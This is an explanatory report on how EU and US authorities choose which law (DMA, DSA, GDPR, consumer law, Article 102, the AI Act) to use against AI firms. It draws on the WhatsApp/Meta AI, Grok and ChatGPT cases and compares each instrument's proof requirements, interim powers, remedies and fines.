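# Choosing Which Law to Use Against AI Firms When Several Apply

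## The laws that apply to AI firms and who enforces them

Companies that build and sell artificial intelligence (AI) must obey several bodies of law at once. Competition and consumer law are decades old and apply to businesses of every kind, while the European Union's AI Act dates from 2024 and covers AI directly. Each law has its own enforcers, and one business decision can interest several of them. An authority that wants to act must then choose its instrument, meaning the law it will use and the power it will use under that law.

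Meta's decision to put a chatbot into WhatsApp could raise questions under several laws. Meta, the American company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, began adding its assistant, Meta AI, to WhatsApp in Europe in March 2025. Users had not asked for it, but Meta displayed it prominently and built it into the search bar. Four months later the Italian Competition Authority (2025) opened an investigation under competition law, on the theory that Meta was using its hold over messaging to push its chatbot on users instead of winning them on merit. Officials who enforce platform law could ask whether Meta combined WhatsApp data with data from its other services, or whether it assessed the assistant's risks before launch. Ireland's Data Protection Commission still had "some open questions" about WhatsApp when the rollout began, according to RTÉ's *Data Protection Commission to keep Meta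 AI features under review*. A consumer authority could examine whether the screen design misled people or pressed them into using the assistant. Since August 2026, officials enforcing the AI Act can also check whether users know that they are talking to a machine.

So five kinds of law apply to one change to one app. In *Decoding Europe's digital regulatory framework* (2026), the Dutch law firm De Brauw warns that, because of such overlaps, dividing compliance work by traditional legal field may serve companies badly. Enforcers that divide their work the same way have the same problem.

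### Ex ante and ex post rules

An ex post rule prohibits harmful conduct, and an enforcer applies it after a firm has acted by investigating the conduct and its effects. An ex ante rule imposes a duty that holds before anyone has shown any harm. The European Union made the *Digital Markets Act* (DMA, 2022) an ex ante law partly because it found its ex post competition rules too laborious and too narrow. EU lawmakers wrote in the preamble that competition enforcement comes after the event and requires "an extensive investigation of often very complex facts" each time. The duties in the DMA therefore apply whatever effect a company's conduct has on a given market.

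Ex ante rules still need enforcement after a breach, but under the DMA the Commission has to prove only that a company failed to do what the law requires, not that the failure caused harm.

### European Union law

Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) prohibits abuse of dominance, meaning harmful conduct by a firm with market power. It is the standard example of an ex post rule. Dominance itself is lawful, but an enforcer must define a market and show the firm's power in it before assessing the conduct. In the WhatsApp affair, the relevant market is consumer communication apps across the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). According to the European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026), Meta has "at first sight" dominated this market since at least January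 2023. The Commission, the EU's executive, enforces Article 102 alongside the national competition authorities of the 27 member states.

The DMA aims to keep digital markets open to newcomers and fair to the businesses that depend on large platforms. It binds only gatekeepers, the large platform companies that the Commission designates. The law presumes that a company qualifies if it meets both a financial test and a user test. Its EU turnover must have reached €7.5 billion in each of the last three years, or its market value €75 billion in the last year. It must also run a service in at least three member states that has had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU for three years. The European Parliament (2026) lists the first designations in a resolution on the DMA. They date from September 2023 and cover Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, ByteDance, Meta and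 Microsoft. Gatekeeper duties apply to ten types of core platform service, including search engines, messaging apps, operating systems and virtual assistants. WhatsApp is one of these services, as heise online's *AI bots on Whatsapp* points out. A gatekeeper may not, for example, combine personal data from such a service with data from its other services unless the user has had a specific choice and consented. The Commission is the only authority that can issue a decision finding a breach, though a national court can also find one when a private party sues.

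The Digital Services Act (DSA) protects people who use online services against illegal content and wider risks, such as electoral manipulation. It binds hosting services, platforms and search engines, and reserves its strictest duties for very large services, meaning those with at least 45 million monthly EU users that the European Commission has designated. Their providers must assess and reduce the risks the services create, which makes the regime largely ex ante. The strictest duties can apply to only part of an app. In January 2026 the Commission, in *Commission designates WhatsApp as Very Large Online Platform* (2026), applied them to WhatsApp because of Channels, a feature for broadcasting updates to a large audience, and noted that private messaging stays outside. When Meta AI reached Europe ten months earlier, Meta already had to give the Commission a risk assessment before launching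 new features, as Agence Europe reported in *Meta rolls out new artificial intelligence functionalities in EU*. That duty can only have come from Facebook and Instagram, which the Commission had designated in 2023. The Commission supervises the very large services together with a national regulator, in Meta's case Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán. Smaller services answer to the regulator of the country where they are based.

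The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects people's rights over information about them. It binds organisations of any size that handle personal data, so it covers both companies that train models on users' posts and companies that store users' chats. A firm needs a legal ground, such as consent, before it handles the data. National data protection authorities enforce the GDPR and can establish a breach without showing that anyone was harmed.

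Consumer law is based on the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, which protects consumers from traders who mislead them or put improper pressure on them. It applies to any business that deals with consumers, whatever its size or market power. Because it is a directive, each member state has written the rules into its own law, and national consumer authorities or courts apply them. In Italy, the same authority enforces both consumer and competition law, so it could in principle have used consumer law in the WhatsApp case, which it opened under Article 102.

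The AI Act protects health, safety and fundamental rights, and is the most clearly ex ante of the European laws. It bans some uses of AI and sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants. It also requires transparency about chatbots and synthetic content, and imposes separate duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks. Most duties fall on the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and fewer on the deployer, which uses it.

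The European Commission and national authorities share enforcement of the AI Act. The Commission, acting through its AI Office, has sole power over general-purpose models. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amended the AI Act in July 2026, widened the Office's power over systems built on those models. The Office now has exclusive power over a system when one corporate group makes both the system and its model, or when the system is part of a very large platform or search engine. Exceptions leave AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure, policing, banking and the courts largely to national authorities. Meta makes both Meta AI and its underlying model, so the AI Office oversees the assistant. A retailer that builds a shopping assistant on another company's model answers to the national authority.

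### United States law

Congress has not passed a general AI statute or anything like the DMA or the DSA. American enforcers therefore rely mostly on broad, old, ex post prohibitions, and the states do much of the enforcement.

The Sherman Act of 1890 protects competition. It bans all firms from making agreements that restrain trade. It also bans monopolisation, which requires monopoly power or a dangerous probability of getting it. The federal Department of Justice enforces the Act, and state attorneys general (the states' chief legal officers) and private companies can also sue. A rival chatbot maker that thinks a platform has shut it out can bring its own case without waiting for a regulator.

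Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act covers both competition and consumer protection, which Europe regulates through separate laws. It bans unfair methods of competition and unfair or deceptive business practices. The ban on unfair or deceptive practices is the main federal consumer protection rule, and it often serves as a data protection rule too because the US has no general federal privacy statute. Section 5 applies to most businesses, with exceptions for banks and some other industries, and only the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can enforce it.

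Every state also has its own consumer-protection statute, usually similar to Section 5. The state attorney general enforces it, and in most states consumers can sue too. These laws apply to AI without amendment. If a company advertises a chatbot as safe for children and it is not, an attorney general can treat the advertisement as deceptive, as with any other product.

A few states, including California and New York, have gone further and passed statutes for developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The California and New York laws are ex ante and require developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The state attorney general can sue over a breach.

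### One enforcer, a lead authority, or all of them

Who can enforce a law matters almost as much as what it prohibits. The Commission is the only regulator that can issue decisions under the DMA. Its decisions apply across the EU, and national authorities may not make decisions that conflict with them. A company therefore has one regulator to deal with, but if the Commission has other priorities, a rival or customer who wants a ruling has to sue in a national court. De Brauw warns that such private suits can undermine the Commission's efforts to keep the rules uniform.

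When a company handles data across borders, the GDPR gives the lead role to the authority of the country where the company has its main EU establishment. That authority runs the case and consults the others, and a board of all the national authorities settles disputes between them. Meta, like many American technology firms, has its European headquarters in Dublin. When a German user complained about WhatsApp in 2018, the Irish Data Protection Commission decided the case, and in 2023 it fined the company €5.5 million. The Commission also refused the board's call for a new, wider investigation of WhatsApp, as the Law Society of Ireland reported in *WhatsApp fined €5.5 million for GDPR breaches*. So the lead authority has a good deal of control over how far a case goes, even when other authorities disagree.

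Consumer law has no such lead authority. Each national authority can act for consumers in its own country, so a company may have to defend the same screen design in several countries, even though the authorities coordinate on cross-border cases. De Brauw lists the number of newly appointed national enforcers as one of the main causes of fragmentation in European digital law.

Article 102 falls between these arrangements because the Commission and every national authority can enforce it. They avoid overlapping cases by agreement. In December 2025 the Commission opened its own WhatsApp case, about a policy that shut rival chatbots out of the app. The case covered the whole European Economic Area except Italy, which the Commission left out to avoid overlap with the Italian proceedings, according to Gazette.ie's *Meta faces probe over WhatsApp AI policy*.

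### Which parts of the AI Act apply today

An enforcer cannot use a duty that has not started to apply, and this mistake is easy to make with the AI Act. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its parts start to apply on different dates, several of which the Digital Omnibus changed. The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk requirements would have begun to apply. The European Union attributed the changes to delays with technical standards and national authorities. Anything written before July 2026 has the old timetable, including *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework* (Graux, Garstka and colleagues, 2025), an otherwise useful study for the European Parliament.

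| Duty | Applies from | Effect of the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Original bans, such as harmful manipulation | 2 February 2025 | None |
| Staff training in AI ("AI literacy") | 2 February 2025 | Weaker duty: support literacy, with no set level to guarantee |
| Duties of general-purpose model providers | 2 August 2025; for models already on the market by then, 2 August 2027 | None on the dates |
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system | 2 August 2026 | None |
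| Marking synthetic audio, images, video and text | 2 August 2026; for systems already on the market by then, 2 December 2026 | Four months' grace for older systems |
| Ban on AI systems for sexual images of real people without consent, and for child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 | New ban |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 | Sixteen months' delay |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 | Twelve months' delay |

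In December 2026, authorities can enforce the EU AI Act's bans, transparency duties and rules for general-purpose models, but not its high-risk requirements. An authority that finds a biased hiring tool this month has to use data protection or equality law, or wait a year for the high-risk requirements to apply.

Waiting for the high-risk requirements to start may not help much, because they will apply to a system already on the market by then only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2030 in any case. A firm with a nearly finished product therefore has a reason to launch it before the requirements start.

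### Inconsistency, duplicate burden and gaps

Graux and colleagues judged that most of the EU's digital laws are reasonable on their own, but that problems arise when they apply together to the same firms. These problems take three forms, which need different remedies.

Inconsistency means that two laws, or two enforcers reading the same law, place conflicting demands on a firm. The GDPR tightly restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity or health. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to look for discriminatory bias, and it is hard to find bias against a group without knowing who belongs to it. The legislature anticipated this conflict and wrote a narrow permission to use sensitive data for this purpose into the AI Act, which the Omnibus has extended to deployers and to other kinds of AI. Other conflicts remain unresolved. Graux and colleagues point to the right to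 have personal data erased, since the law is unclear about what a company must do once the data is embedded in a complex model.

A duplicate burden arises where the laws agree and a firm has to do the same work twice. An organisation that uses a high-risk system may owe both a data protection impact assessment under the GDPR and a fundamental rights impact assessment under the AI Act, with different scopes and different supervisors. The Omnibus lets it cross-refer from one to the other, which slightly reduces the paperwork but keeps both duties. RTÉ reported that Meta blamed Europe's "complex regulatory system" for the late arrival of its assistant, which had launched in the United States in 2023. That explanation may be self-serving, but the complaint is common enough that the Commission has started a simplification programme.

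Gaps are harder to find, because a firm that complains about contradictory or repeated duties has no reason to report a missing one. Some gaps lie in the law itself. In July 2026 members of the European Parliament raised concerns about an incognito mode for AI on WhatsApp, which makes past conversations disappear immediately. Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen answered that the EU's AI and digital rules do not explicitly rule out such a system and that she would monitor it, according to MLex's *WhatsApp’s AI incognito mode under 'monitoring' for possible EU AI Act breach* (2026). Other gaps exist because rules do not apply yet, as with the high-risk requirements, or because the Commission has yet to make a designation. Virtual assistants have been on the DMA's list since 2022, but Graux and colleagues noted that as of October 2025 the Commission had not designated any AI system as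 a core platform service.

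## Working out which laws reach an AI product

Most European digital laws apply to a firm because of a role it plays, and one firm can play different roles for different products. An enforcer therefore has to work out the firm's roles one service at a time. Five roles cover most AI cases: gatekeeper, provider of a very large platform or search engine, data controller, trader, and provider of an AI model. Each role the firm plays adds a law the enforcer could use.

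Competition law needs no such test, because Article 102 applies to every business, although an enforcer still has to prove dominance. American enforcers also have less to sort out at this stage, because Section 5 and the state consumer statutes cover almost any company that sells a chatbot. Only the state laws on frontier models depend on the company having a special role.

### The five roles

The gatekeeper role is the easiest to check, because a company has it only if the Commission has designated it. The designation covers particular services, so Alphabet's duties for Google Search do not automatically extend to everything Alphabet makes. Some duties reach further, such as the limit on combining personal data across services. A gatekeeper's chatbot can therefore fall partly under the DMA without being a core platform service.

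The Commission must also designate a service as a very large online platform (VLOP) or very large online search engine (VLOSE). Its *List of designated VLOPs and VLOSEs* gives, for each service, the user numbers the company reported and the enforcement steps the Commission has taken. A service with fewer than 45 million users can still have lighter DSA duties if it hosts content or works as a search engine.

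Under the GDPR, a firm is a data controller if it decides why and how to use personal data, and no authority has to designate it as one. A firm that only follows a controller's instructions is a processor and has fewer duties. An AI company can be a controller when it trains a model and a processor when it handles a business customer's chats. Controllers also have duties towards people who have never used their products. In *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools and AI model training* (4 December 2026), Ireland's Data Protection Commission pointed out that an agent connected to someone's email can read messages from people who do not know it exists. Several companies that the regulator did not name had planned to train models on such messages and have now committed not to.

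Nearly every company that offers a chatbot to the public is a trader, even if the chatbot is free, but a company that sells only to other businesses usually is not.

Under the AI Act, a company can be the provider of a general-purpose model, a system built on one (such as a chatbot), or both. Each role has its own duties.

### One chatbot in four settings

Suppose a company trains a general-purpose model and builds a chatbot from it. The company could put the chatbot into a messaging app it owns, sell it as a separate app, let it search the web, or supply the model to other developers through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to the model. The model could be identical in all four settings, but the company's roles would differ.

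| Setting | Gatekeeper (DMA) | Very large service (DSA) | Controller (GDPR) | Trader (consumer law) | Provider (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built into the company's messaging app | Yes, if the Commission has designated the app | Usually not for private chats; possibly for public features | Yes | Yes | Of model and system |
| Standalone app, no web search | No, as things stand | No, unless it also works as a public platform | Yes | Yes | Of model and system |
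| Searches the web | Possible, as a search engine | Yes, if designated; the threshold is 45 million monthly EU users | Yes | Yes | Of model and system |
| Supplied through an API | Not for the model itself; possible for a cloud service | No | Yes for training data; often only a processor for customers' chats | Usually no; the developer is | Of the model; the developer provides the system |

The GDPR and the AI Act apply to the company in every row, although its duties vary. Whether the platform laws apply depends much more on the setting. In the messaging app, the company's ownership of the app matters most. If an outside firm owned the chatbot instead, the app's owner would still be the gatekeeper, and the chatbot firm might be the one asking for protection, as rival chatbot makers did in the WhatsApp case.

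In the API row, responsibility is divided between two firms. If a bank's customer assistant gives misleading advice, the bank is the trader and usually the data controller too, while the company that trained the model is mainly responsible for the model. An enforcer that starts with the best-known company involved may pick the wrong defendant.

Putting the same chatbot into a public social network would change the DSA answer in the table's first row. That happened with Grok.

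### Grok inside X

Grok is a group of AI models from Elon Musk's company xAI. On X, Musk's social network, users could instruct a Grok account in public posts. In late 2025 and early 2026, people used it to undress real women and children in photographs and place them in sexual poses. The French law scholar Suzanne Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that users spread at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images generated by Grok on X.

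X was already a very large platform, so the Commission could use the DSA's strictest duties when it opened a formal case on 26 January 2026. It is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of bringing Grok into its service, and whether X sent it a special risk assessment before launching functions with a critical effect on the platform's risks (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The duties to assess and reduce risks come from Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA (Bellissens, *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*, 2026). They apply to X as a platform, so the Commission does not need to show that Grok itself is a service under the DSA.

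The Commission does need to show that Grok falls within what X had to assess. X had published three annual risk reports, and Vergnolle found that none of them mentioned Grok. Based on the legal and technical links between the two, Vergnolle concluded that Grok is either part of X's service or a "related system", which Article 34 also requires a platform to assess, so X should have covered it either way. The argument seems sound for a chatbot that replies in public on the platform. It matters beyond this case because a company that could leave an AI feature out of its report would in effect decide for itself how far the DSA applies. Vergnolle wants the Commission to use the decision to define a related system.

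The Commission had announced no outcome when Vergnolle wrote on 3 December 2026, more than ten months after the case opened. It can order interim measures while the case runs, according to PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks*. By opening the case, it also took over the power to enforce the DSA on these points from national regulators.

That transfer of power affects only the DSA. On 17 February, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2026) opened a GDPR inquiry into the same images. It is examining whether X had a legal ground for processing the personal data in them, built data protection into the design, and carried out the required impact assessment. The Irish authority leads for the whole EU because X's European company is based in Ireland. It was already investigating the use of Europeans' public posts on X to train Grok's models (Data Protection Commission, 2025). A third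 concern arose in November 2026, about data on other people that X's AI agent, Grok Bot, had gathered. EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026) reported that X stopped using this data for training after the regulator asked it to. So the GDPR has reached Grok in training, image generation and use as an agent, while the European Commission's DSA case concerns its effects on a platform.

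Other authorities acted under other laws. By February 2026 the UK's data protection regulator had opened an investigation, French police had raided X's Paris offices in a criminal inquiry, and Indonesia and Malaysia had imposed bans, according to European Business Magazine's *EU Opens Formal Investigation Into X Over Grok’s Sexualised AI Deepfakes* (2026). In October, Ofcom (2026), the British communications regulator, published an update on its own Grok investigation.

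The AI Act was of little use when the scandal broke, because it did not yet ban systems that make such images. The new ban started on 2 December 2026. Vergnolle doubts that more provisions are the best answer when regulators have not vigorously enforced the ones they have. That is a fair criticism in X's case, since the DSA already covered the harm. But the DSA would probably not have covered a "nudification" app with no public platform attached, and the new ban does.

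### ChatGPT as a search engine

ChatGPT is not part of a social network, so the Commission could not reach it in the way it reached Grok and used its search function instead. ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, reported that this function had an average of 120.4 million monthly EU users in the six months to 30 September 2025. That was far above the threshold for a very large service, but it did not determine what kind of service ChatGPT was.

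The DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search "in principle, all websites" and returns results "in any format". A written answer can be a result in that sense, and ChatGPT has been able to search the web for some years. But people also use it to draft letters, write software or talk about their problems, often without any search. In *Between search and platform*, Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) described ChatGPT as a hybrid of search engine and platform, pointing to its persistent conversations and the custom versions that users can make.

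The European Commission began assessing ChatGPT in October 2025 and aimed to finish in the first quarter of 2026, according to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform*. It did not designate ChatGPT as a very large online search engine until 31 August 2026, the date given in its announcement, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. By then OpenAI was reporting about 159.1 million monthly users of ChatGPT search, and Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A “Very Large Online Search Engine” In The EU* noted that no AI chatbot had received the designation before.

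According to Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026), the Commission accepted that ChatGPT is a "hybrid service" but reasoned that it still qualifies as a search engine because it can respond to users' queries, including by searching the web. The DSA's general duties for search engines already apply, but the extra duties apply only from January 2027. Until then, an enforcer cannot accuse OpenAI of failing to assess ChatGPT's systemic risks under the DSA.

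The label affects those duties. The DSA bans deceptive interface design on "online platforms" and requires platforms open to minors to protect them. It also requires hosting services to let people report illegal content. None of these rules covers search engines as such. As the provider of a very large search engine, OpenAI will have to address risks to minors and to users' mental health through its general risk assessment, which leaves it more choice about how. If the public sharing of custom chatbots makes part of ChatGPT a platform, the platform rules could apply to that part too.

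It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the 159.1 million people who use search are only part of ChatGPT's audience. They read the decision as not separating ChatGPT's functions, and compare it with the Snapchat designation, which covered the social network but not the messaging. They suggest that ordinary chat could count as a "related system" of the search engine, the concept Vergnolle applies to Grok. This is plausible because search and chat share a model and a window, but the argument is harder to make than for Grok because a conversation may have nothing to do with search. The Commission may have to take a position once OpenAI delivers its first risk assessment.

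Even under the narrow reading, researchers who pass a vetting process will be able to request data from OpenAI to study systemic risks, and OpenAI will have to publish a record of the advertisements it shows. Vermeulen and Lemoine also expect the risk assessment to cover how ChatGPT chooses and cites news sources, since the DSA lists media pluralism among the interests at risk.

### Chatbots that the Digital Services Act misses

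The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) mostly does not cover a chatbot that neither searches the web nor belongs to a platform. The law was written for intermediaries, which carry, store or help people find content from others. A chatbot writes its own answers and gives them to one person rather than to the public. The app may be a host for the prompts and files people store in it, but its answers fit that definition less easily, because a host stores information that a user supplies.

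*Enforcement spotlight* (2026), by the European think tank CFG, places AI companions, creative tools and one-to-one chatbot conversations in this gap. A companion app may be designed to keep a lonely teenager talking for hours and may respond badly when the teenager mentions self-harm. The DSA would require a very large social network to look for such risks in advance and reduce them. CFG argues that the Commission could not have used the DSA if Grok's images had come from a standalone chatbot.

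The gap has narrowed since CFG published its analysis in the spring of 2026, before the ChatGPT decision. Most leading general assistants can now search the web, so the Commission could treat them as it treated ChatGPT once they have enough users. Image generators and companion apps without search are still not covered, and the strictest duties do not apply to any service with fewer than 45 million EU users. A companion app that lets people publish characters for others to use might count as an online platform because it distributes users' content, but the law would not necessarily cover the private conversations.

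A company outside the DSA is still regulated. The owner of a companion app is a controller under data protection law and a trader under consumer law, and must tell people that they are talking to an AI system. The AI Act also bans manipulative systems that are likely to cause significant harm. These laws let an authority act against a particular wrong, but unlike the DSA, they do not require the company to regularly study how its whole service affects the public and submit that study to independent auditors. The AI Act's duties for the most capable models include testing for serious risks, but CFG notes that they concern the model, not how a product affects people at scale.

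Lawmakers could close the gap in two ways, both with drawbacks. They could bring chatbots into the DSA, but they would have to redefine an intermediary, and CFG warns that the effects on the rest of the law would be hard to predict. They could instead add duties for widely used applications to the AI Act, which CFG thinks may be the more natural place. Neither change looks close, because the EU has spent 2026 simplifying its digital rules. For now, an enforcer with a complaint about a companion app will usually have to choose among data protection law, consumer law and the AI Act.

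### Whether to list AI under the Digital Markets Act

The DMA has a similar difficulty, because lawmakers wrote its list of ten core platform services before ChatGPT appeared. In its first formal review of the law, published on 28 April 2026, the Commission concluded that the DMA was fit for purpose and needed no legislative revision, CFG reports. It did not propose a category for AI, but named AI and cloud computing as priorities for enforcement under the existing list.

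Supporters of this approach argue that the current categories already cover the AI that matters most. Google places AI summaries in its search results and Apple builds AI functions into the iPhone's operating system, and both the search engine and the operating system are core platform services. In January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings, without needing a new category, on whether Google must give rival AI services the same access to Android features as its own assistant, Gemini, and whether it must share search data with chatbot providers. The DMA also lists virtual assistants as a core platform service, defining them as software that handles requests and gives access to other services or controls devices. An agent that books a flight or orders groceries fits this definition rather well, unlike a chatbot that only answers questions.

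Gatekeepers oppose a new category for a different reason. They say AI markets are still changing quickly and early intervention could stifle innovation. The American ambassador to the EU, Andrew Puzder, has added that over-regulating American companies could exclude the EU from the AI economy. His threat is political, but the gatekeepers' point about timing deserves an answer, because regulators could easily mistake an early leader for a lasting one.

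Those who want a separate category reply that the existing list covers AI mainly where it is part of an older product. A company that became powerful through a standalone assistant could then stay outside the DMA, however many businesses depended on it to reach customers. They can also argue that market positions harden quickly, because gatekeepers have data and distribution that newcomers lack, and that the DMA was supposed to act before such advantages became permanent. The *Joint paper by the members of the HLG on Artificial Intelligence*, from the High-Level Group of regulators who advise the Commission on the DMA, supports part of this case. It identifies data from users' interactions with AI as key to competition and says that gatekeepers do not share it. The paper does not call for a new category, but it asks for clarity about how far the present law covers AI services.

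The ChatGPT decision has weakened the case for a new category somewhat, at least for assistants that search. Search engines are on the DMA's list, and the definition is almost the same as the DSA's. Vermeulen and Lemoine therefore think a gatekeeper designation for OpenAI "no longer looks far-fetched", though they call the test heavier. OpenAI would have to meet the financial threshold and have enough business users as well as consumers. The law presumes a lasting position only after a company has been above the user thresholds for three years, which is unlikely to happen for OpenAI before 2028. The Commission can designate a company sooner after a market investigation, but it would have to prove the company's importance without the presumption. A company in a new category would face the same thresholds. The category would help mainly with large AI services that are neither search engines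 nor virtual assistants.

### Where several laws meet

The role test often shows that several laws apply, and the High-Level Group's paper helps identify which of their duties cover the same conduct. The group's AI sub-group prepared it after a meeting in April 2025, with contributions from data protection, consumer, competition and media regulators. The paper mostly maps provisions, and the only judgment it discusses, on Meta, concerns authorities' duty to cooperate. Three of its examples matter most for chatbots.

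Portability means that a customer can take data from one service to another. Long-time users of an assistant may hesitate to switch if a rival would know nothing about them. The GDPR gives people a right to receive the personal data they have provided to any controller that relies on their consent or a contract. The DMA gives a stronger right, with continuous, real-time access that includes data generated by using the service, but it binds only gatekeepers on their core platform services. The Data Act, a 2023 EU law on access to data, requires cloud contracts to let customers switch providers, which helps businesses that run their own AI on rented computers. For a standalone chatbot, only the GDPR right is likely to be available, and it may not cover everything the assistant has inferred about the person.

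More laws can apply to manipulative design, often called dark patterns. The High-Level Group gives the example of AI-written search results that conceal a commercial purpose. The example is timely because OpenAI announced in the summer of 2026 that advertisers would be able to place ads in ChatGPT across Europe. If an answer recommended a hotel without disclosing that the hotel had paid for the recommendation, consumer law would be the most direct instrument. A data protection authority could step in if the company had used personal data unfairly to choose the recommendation. The AI Act's ban on manipulation would apply only if significant harm was likely, and a disappointing hotel stay is very unlikely to meet that threshold. The DMA prohibits a gatekeeper from using design to avoid its duties, so it would apply only if one of those duties was involved.

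The DSA is probably not another candidate here, because its ban on deceptive design covers online platforms and excludes practices that consumer law or the GDPR already covers. Although the High-Level Group lists all five laws together, an enforcer has to read the exclusions before treating them as alternatives.

The laws' transparency rules mostly give different people different information. A person who has been refused a loan by an automated system can ask for an explanation under the GDPR. The AI Act adds a further right to an explanation, but only for decisions that rely on high-risk systems, and the requirements for those systems do not yet apply. Under the DSA, users of a platform can learn the main criteria behind its recommendations. The DMA requires gatekeepers to give advertisers and publishers information about advertising that ordinary users would not see. The High-Level Group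 worries that users may not read five notices about one product, and wants authorities to agree on what counts as a clear disclosure.

The group also found that the laws lack shared terms and definitions for AI services. ChatGPT, for example, is a search engine under the DSA and an AI system under the AI Act, and the Commission has not designated it under the DMA. An enforcer therefore has to establish the company's role separately under each law it wants to use.

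## What an enforcer weighs when several laws apply

Few authorities can choose freely among these laws. Even the European Commission has no power under the GDPR. According to the table of enforcers in De Gregorio and Vicinanza's *The Enforcement of European Digital Regulation*, Ireland's competition and consumer authority enforces three of the laws listed, and the Irish data protection authority enforces little beyond the GDPR. So an authority often chooses only whether to act or leave the case to another. Complainants also choose, by deciding which authority to write to. Under the DMA, rivals and users may report a gatekeeper to the Commission, which has no obligation to follow up.

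An invented case helps to compare the options. A phone maker has a worldwide turnover of €50 billion and is a gatekeeper for its operating system. It adds an AI assistant to its phones. Only this assistant responds to a spoken wake word, so rival assistants are harder to use. The firm also trains its model on users' voice recordings without asking them, although the set-up screen promises that recordings never leave the phone.

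### Fit and proof

The most important factor is how closely a law's duty matches the firm's conduct, because an authority can only order a firm to stop what the law forbids. The DMA requires gatekeepers to give rivals the same access to a phone's features as their own services get, which fits the wake word almost exactly. The GDPR covers the recordings, and consumer law, or Section 5 in the United States, covers the false promise. The AI Act offers little against any of this conduct, even though the product is an AI assistant.

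What an enforcer must prove largely determines how much evidence it needs and how long the case takes. The European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 1/2003* (2002), which governs Article 102 cases, puts the burden of proof on whoever alleges the breach. Against the phone maker, the Commission would have to prove dominance, show that reserving the wake word could harm competition, and answer any defence the company raised, such as security. Under the DMA, it would only have to show that rivals lack the required access.

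The GDPR puts part of the burden of proof on the firm, which must be able to demonstrate that it complied. If the phone maker has no record of a legal ground for using the recordings, that counts against it. A consumer authority would have to show that the false promise was likely to change an average customer's decision, but not that anyone lost money.

### Speed and temporary orders

Speed matters because a late decision may not bring back competitors that have given up. Under the DMA, the Commission must try to reach a decision within 12 months of opening a case, although nothing happens if it misses the target. Article 102 and the DSA have no such target. A 2025 EU regulation sets time limits for cross-border GDPR cases, but it applies only from April 2027.

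Interim measures can protect people or rivals while a slow case runs. Under competition law, for example, the Commission can order a firm to supply a product or stop a practice until the investigation ends (European Commission, 2024). The Commission needs a prima facie finding, meaning that the evidence points to a breach at first sight. There must also be a risk of damage, and the type of damage depends on the law. Article 102 requires a risk of serious and irreparable damage to competition. The DMA requires a risk of serious and irreparable damage to business users or end users, so the likely collapse of one small assistant maker might be enough even if the wider market survived. The DSA requires a risk of serious damage to users, which need not be irreparable.

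The Commission has seldom used the Article 102 power. Before its WhatsApp order of 2026, the best-known use under the 2003 regulation was against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019. Vesterdorf (2019) argued that frequent orders could discourage innovation, because firms might hesitate to invest if an authority could stop a new product "almost from the get-go". This objection is serious when an order blocks a launch, but weaker when it restores access rivals already had, since the firm can withdraw that access again if it wins.

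### Remedy

The remedy matters because it changes what the firm does next. A fine goes to the public budget and does not directly help shut-out rivals or misled users. Under Article 102, the Commission can order any proportionate change needed to end the abuse, including a break-up in extreme cases. It can also close a case by making the firm's promises binding. The DMA allows binding promises only in a separate procedure for gatekeepers that systematically break its rules. An enforcer that hopes to negotiate may therefore prefer competition law. If it knows exactly which technical access it wants, it may prefer a DMA specification decision, which spells out how the gatekeeper must comply.

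A data protection authority could order the phone maker to stop using the recordings and delete them. The American FTC has gone further in some settlements and required firms to delete models trained on wrongly obtained data. Neither remedy would give rivals access to the wake word.

### The instruments compared

The fines and conditions in this table come from the laws themselves. Only the DMA sets a target for how long a whole case should take, so the other durations are based on past cases.

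| Instrument | What the enforcer must prove | Interim power | Usual duration | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 102 | Dominance, and conduct capable of harming competition | Yes, for serious and irreparable damage to competition | Several years | 10% of worldwide turnover |
| DMA | Gatekeeper status and failure to meet a duty | Yes, for serious and irreparable damage to users or business users | Target of 12 months; the first two fines took 13 | 10%; 20% for a similar breach within eight years |
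| DSA, very large services | Failure to meet a duty, such as reducing systemic risks | Yes, for serious damage to users | No limit; the first fine took about two years | 6% of worldwide turnover |
| GDPR | Breach of a data protection duty; the firm must be able to show compliance | Yes; urgent national measures last up to three months | Often years in cross-border cases | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher; half that for lesser breaches |
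| Consumer law | A practice likely to distort an average consumer's decision | Yes, under national procedures | Varies by country | National; in coordinated EU cases the ceiling must be at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned |
| AI Act | Breach of a specific duty or ban; some bans also require likely significant harm | National authorities can restrict a system; the Commission can request limits on a model and fine a refusal | Too new to have a usual length | €35 million or 7% for banned practices; €15 million or 3% for most other breaches; whichever is higher |
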